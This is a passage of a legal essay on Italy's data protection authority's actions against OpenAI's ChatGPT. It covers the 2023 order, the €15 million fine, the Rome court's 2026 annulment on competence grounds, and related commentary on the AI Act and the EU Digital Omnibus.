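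Azzollini defended the order, arguing that a public authority must apply the law. Some critics thought the GDPR was poorly suited to AI, so the Garante should have held back. She replied that an authority must first protect people's rights and can start a cooperative dialogue with the company afterwards, which is roughly what happened.

She also answered the objection that search engines return false information too. Users of a search engine compare and judge the sources themselves, whereas ChatGPT gives them a finished answer whose sources have disappeared in training. A search engine can also remove a particular result on request.

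Azzollini's case against legitimate interest is weaker. She writes that a company can rely on this legal basis only if its interest coincides with, or resembles, that of the people concerned, and that ChatGPT's errors harm those people. The GDPR's balancing test is less strict, because it allows the two interests to conflict. Six days after her article, the Garante offered OpenAI a choice of two legal bases, one of which was legitimate interest.

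Finocchiaro shared Scudiero's concern about national authorities acting separately. But she and Pollicino did not treat the violations as a pretext for stopping progress. In their 28 April column, she and her co-authors wrote, much as Azzollini had, that OpenAI "decided to close ChatGPT in Italy".

### Law and public education

That column, by Luca De Biase, Finocchiaro and Pollicino, appeared on the day ChatGPT returned. They wrote that Europe's vision should "certainly not" be to stop innovation and technology. They thought the open letter had caused more of a stir than its importance warranted. In their account, Europe wanted to compete with the United States and China through regulation, and to base its rules on human dignity.

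But they doubted that people could use those rules. Someone who wants to assert a right against a digital platform usually does so alone, through an interface the platform designed. The three authors therefore argued that rules are not enough to protect people and that education matters most. Many people already believed whatever a search engine returned, and the authors expected users to trust ChatGPT's unverified answers even more because it writes as persuasively as a human.

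Education would help with half of Anna's problem. A neighbour who knows that chatbots make things up might check before telling the town that Anna went bankrupt. But education would not give her control over how her data is used, and her reputation would still depend on how careful other people are. The Garante's information campaign was instead meant to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask for it to be erased. People can benefit from knowing this even if their neighbours never learn to doubt a chatbot.

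### Did her call for new rules fit her method?

Finocchiaro applies existing law first and asks for a new rule only where a gap remains. Yet she and Pollicino called on EU lawmakers in an April column two days after the order, before OpenAI had replied to it. In her later book *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?*, according to Scalera, she traced the "urgency to regulate" AI to fear. The April column may have been an example of that urgency.

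Two points support her. The AI Act was already under negotiation, so she was asking lawmakers to fill a gap in a pending bill, a more modest request than a new law on chatbots. The February column had also followed the sequence she recommends. It began with constitutional principles such as dignity, which it treated as already offering guidance, and only then turned to the AI Act proposal and its gaps. It raised the GDPR at the end, as a partial answer to one of those gaps.

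In a column of 19 September 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo*, Finocchiaro and Pollicino compare general rules to a "law of animals" and special rules to a "law of horses". They say general rules can settle many questions, but a few need special rules. Contracts do not need special rules, because a contract concluded by an AI system is still a contract, as the *Quoine* case in Singapore illustrated, and lawmakers only need to adapt the existing rules.

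They saw a need for new models in three areas. Copyright law still reflects the Romantic period in which it arose, so it may need another concept of authorship for AI-generated works. They would keep fault-based liability when a system is deterministic and someone can find the error. If its results are unpredictable, they would assign liability regardless of fault, potentially to several parties, because the harm may come from the program, the data or a malicious prompt.

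The third area is personal data. Finocchiaro and Pollicino considered it unrealistic to base AI on individual consent alone, because AI uses flows of data rather than single items. They mention that the ChatGPT case used other legal bases, such as legitimate interest. But legitimate interest was already in the GDPR, so their example suggests that existing law can be applied to AI without a new model for personal data. They do not describe what a new model would look like.

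The two also mention that they were among the more than 120 European professors who had signed an appeal for the AI Act to require an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. So Finocchiaro was willing to ask for special rules when she thought the general ones left something out.

It is less clear whether the ChatGPT case justified the request. Within a month, the Garante had used existing law to obtain a privacy policy on training, opt-out forms and a change of legal basis from OpenAI. The GDPR already gave people the right to have false statements about them corrected, but OpenAI still had no technical method for doing this, and lawmakers could not supply one. A better AI Act would not have prevented the fragmentation that worried her either, because the Act leaves the GDPR and its national authorities in place.

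Her call is easier to defend when it concerns disinformation. If a chatbot invents a vaccine side effect, the accuracy principle that the Garante invoked does not apply, because the claim is not about an identifiable person. Finocchiaro, De Biase and Pollicino pointed out that gap in February, before the Garante intervened.

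## The €15 million fine, its annulment and her call for simpler European rules

The Garante's investigation went on for eighteen months after ChatGPT returned to Italy. In decision 755 of 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision, because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

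### What the Garante found

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024 and heard its defence that spring. According to the later judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court, the authority found five violations:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023 (Article 33 of the GDPR).
- It did not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data (Articles 5(2) and 6).
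- Its privacy policy fell short of the transparency rules (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).
- It had no system for verifying users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1)).
- It did not carry out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

In March 2023 the Garante wrote that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for training. Its final decision, as the court restates it, found more narrowly that OpenAI could not show it had chosen one in time, which is a failure of accountability. OpenAI had told the Garante in May 2023 that it relied on legitimate interest. According to Garante Privacy, it also said that it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data and removed some personal information when it fine-tuned the models. Such measures help in a balancing test, but they don't show when OpenAI carried one out. So even if the court had upheld the decision,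 developers would still not know whether legitimate interest covers an article like Anna's.

The finding about the campaign stems from the dispute of May 2023. After the Garante objected to the newspaper interview and advertisements, OpenAI offered to place messages on national television and radio. The Garante replied in June that the plans were below its expectations and would hardly reach its intended audience. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

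Decision 755 ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, and the Garante would approve the content in advance. The Garante had never used this power, which comes from Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante therefore kept the violations it considered complete before that date and referred the ongoing ones to Ireland, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains.

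Accounts differ on which violations the Garante kept. Chiara's (2025) case report lists breaches of the accuracy principle and of Article 8, on children's consent, among the Garante's findings, but the court mentions neither when it restates the findings. A chatbot that keeps inventing facts about people is clearly committing a continuing violation, so the Garante may have left accuracy to Ireland. If so, the Italian fine did not cover the complaint closest to Anna's.

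OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to Newsday. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary also questions whether it was proportionate, because the Garante had fined Clearview AI only €5 million more for mass biometric surveillance. But it describes the findings as hard to contest.

### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, including that the fine was too high and that the Garante had not explained why the GDPR applied to the company from the day ChatGPT launched. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, in judgment 4153/2026, Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first ground, that the Garante was not competent, and left the other nine undecided.

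She started from the one-stop-shop, but the GDPR contains no express rule for a company that acquires an establishment halfway through a case.

Colla filled this gap with Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The Board wrote that creating a main or single establishment during proceedings "will allow the controller to benefit from the one-stop-shop", in the English wording used in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. A pending case then moves to the new lead authority, unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The opinion is soft law, but Colla treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR.

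On this reading, the outcome depends on the dates. The Garante lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but it should have handed over the file as soon as Ireland became lead authority on 15 February, more than eight months before the Garante's decision.

The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations, and that any violation OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024 fell under the rules in force at the time, which let each national authority act on its own territory. It relied on a paragraph in which the EDPB had written that the questions before it concerned "mainly" continuing violations.

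Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her reading, the Board was just observing that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long violation. She also rejected the argument about earlier rules, because the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed.

Her best argument is that a court has to know which authority is competent before it turns to the merits. If competence depended on whether a violation was complete, someone would have to examine the violation to find out who may examine it. Several authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

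She added that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act in purely local cases, in urgent cases, and when the lead authority declines to handle the case, but she found that none of these exceptions applied.

One of Colla's supporting arguments is weak, though her main reasoning does not rely on it. She cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, in which the Garante's power to act depended on there being an Italian company or a stable organisation in Italy, and OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, this requirement would prevent the Garante from fining any company without a presence in Italy, even one with no establishment anywhere in the EU and therefore no lead authority.

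The annulment does not mean that the court found in OpenAI's favour on the training, the missing breach notification or the age checks. By contrast, a Luxembourg court that annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon in the same month largely upheld the findings of violations, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. It annulled the fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Developers can therefore learn something about what the GDPR requires from the Amazon case, but they can learn only which authority to expect from the Rome judgment.

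### Can anyone still judge the launch of ChatGPT?

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga are not sure that anyone can. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. Colla explained why the Garante no longer had competence over the case, but did not explain how the Irish authority could have acquired it.

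The breach notification is their clearest example. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, points out that OpenAI's 72-hour deadline to notify passed before it had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. If the Garante may no longer punish the failure to notify and Ireland never could, OpenAI has escaped the rule.

Christakis and Monga also apply the judgment to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, then on Colla's reasoning the fine would be invalid and every other pending case would fail too.

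Christakis and Monga are right that the judgment has a gap here, but Opinion 8/2019 partly fills it. In the passage that Colla quotes, the EDPB wrote that the transferred proceeding continues before the new lead authority. Transferring a case would make little sense if the new authority had no power to decide it. They also go too far in writing that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. Colla discussed the distinction at length, though she never classified the individual violations as finished or continuing.

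The incentive they describe still exists. A company under investigation in several countries can move all the cases to one authority, and has some choice over which one, as long as its establishment there is genuine. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

If the Garante appeals, the question could go first to the Court of Cassation. The day after the ruling, the authority could not say whether it would appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons. The reasons became public on 28 May, and PPC Land wrote afterwards that an appeal was still possible. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority other than the Garante, including Ireland's, had published a final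 decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026.

### The 2023 warning about fragmentation

Finocchiaro and Pollicino warned in April 2023, long before the fine, that separate action by national authorities could fragment Europe. They were therefore not commenting on the fine or what followed.

Several European authorities opened investigations, but only Italy reached a final decision and others passed their files to Dublin, so Europe did not end up with 27 conflicting orders. Fragmentation arose within the Italian case, when the Garante divided one company's conduct between itself and the Irish authority. Colla cited the risk of such a split as one reason for her ruling. The warning therefore identified a real problem, although it mainly hurt the Garante, which had acted alone.

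A single lead authority has not clearly done better. PPC Land cites a claim by the privacy group NOYB that only 0.6% of the fines the Irish authority has issued have been collected. NOYB is a campaign group, and large sums are still under appeal, but a fine that takes years to become final does little for the people whose data a company used.

Ireland has had more success without fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish authority to pause its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta resumed in May 2025, it had improved its notices, objection tools and technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), describes what appears to be the same case without naming the company. The Garante did not lead the case but was evidently able to influence it, as it studied the documents, proposed changes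 and joined numerous online meetings.

Two later measures address coordination directly. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the mandate of its ChatGPT task force to cover generative AI cases outside the one-stop-shop. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases, which will apply from 2027.

### Rights need a procedure

By June 2023 Finocchiaro saw a second source of fragmentation in the drafting of the AI Act. The European Parliament had just adopted its position on the Act with 499 votes in favour. On 16 June, Finocchiaro, Paolucci and Pollicino published a column in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto*, in which they compared the EU's rush to regulate to a gold rush and warned that not everything in it was gold.

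They liked much of the text. It protected fundamental rights on issues such as facial recognition, required transparency from developers of foundation models, and divided responsibilities sensibly between those developers and the organisations that use AI systems.

They objected to recital 84a. It invited deployers to give people new mechanisms for asserting their rights when someone violates the Act, which academics and civil society had long wanted, but it did not specify how these mechanisms should work. A recital also creates no enforceable right on its own, because it is the part of an EU law that explains the law's aims.

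The three authors expected that each deployer would have to invent its own procedure, which would give private companies too much power and too much responsibility. They also expected people harmed by an AI system to get different levels of protection depending on whose system it was. They saw a possible conflict with constitutional principles such as the right of defence. They blamed the legislator, who had rushed to cover as many subjects as possible in the Act without always working out the details. Finocchiaro raises the same concern about haste in her 2024 book.

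The GDPR was their counterexample, but the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is. Under the GDPR, too, people usually have to write to the company first. But the company must answer within a month, and someone who gets no answer can complain to an authority. If a bank's AI system rejected Anna's loan application, the GDPR would make clear whom to ask and how long to wait, which Recital 84a would not have done.

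The OpenAI case, which the authors could not have foreseen, complicates their argument. They presented the GDPR as the better model and wrote that experience with data protection had shown how crucial clearly defined procedures are. Yet the largest Italian case on generative AI failed because the GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an establishment during an investigation, and the Garante and the court interpreted a non-binding opinion on the point differently.

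Finocchiaro and colleagues concluded that both the market and individuals need clarity, and that regulation should protect rights effectively while encouraging innovation. This is a call for simpler rules in the sense of rules that people can use, not necessarily fewer rules, since a workable remedy would have made the Act longer. The two individual remedies in the final Act partly met the objection.

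### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed a much broader simplification on 19 November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A companion proposal covered the AI Act.

The Omnibus's main changes for AI training would be to expressly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis and to create an exception for special categories of sensitive data that end up in a dataset incidentally. If Anna's article mentioned her illness, a developer could rely on that exception instead of the case law on search engines. Other amendments would limit the right of access, allow more exceptions to the duty to inform people, and change the rules on automated decisions.

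Decision 755 is a useful test of how much this would matter. The Omnibus would require companies to notify an authority of a breach only if it is likely to create a high risk for people. OpenAI could have argued that a breach involving names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards fell below that threshold. The finding on legal basis would probably have stood, because a company allowed to rely on legitimate interest must still assess it beforehand and be able to prove that it did. An express legal basis would not have produced an age check either.

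The most substantial objection comes from the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the Garante's annual report, their joint opinion of 10 February 2026 supports the aim of simplification and many of the measures, including the higher threshold for notifying breaches. The two bodies accepted the provisions on legitimate interest and incidental sensitive data in principle, but wanted better drafting. They insisted on keeping a general prohibition on automated decisions, with specific exceptions.

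They were very critical of the new definition of personal data. They thought it would narrow the concept on which the whole GDPR depends and tie it to subjective criteria, making the law less certain. The EDPB had supported other reforms, so this criticism is hard to dismiss as a reflex. In July 2025 it had backed a proposal to exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees, rather than 250, from keeping records of their processing, because the change left the GDPR's core principles alone. It had also promised templates of its own, including a common form for reporting breaches.

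The June 2023 column came more than two years before the Omnibus, so it cannot count as a verdict on it. But its concern that people should be able to see how to enforce their rights helps distinguish between the amendments. A common form for reporting breaches saves companies work without reducing Anna's rights. A definition of personal data that depends on each company's circumstances could save companies far more work, but Anna would have to find out what a company is able to do with her data before she knew whether she had any rights against it.
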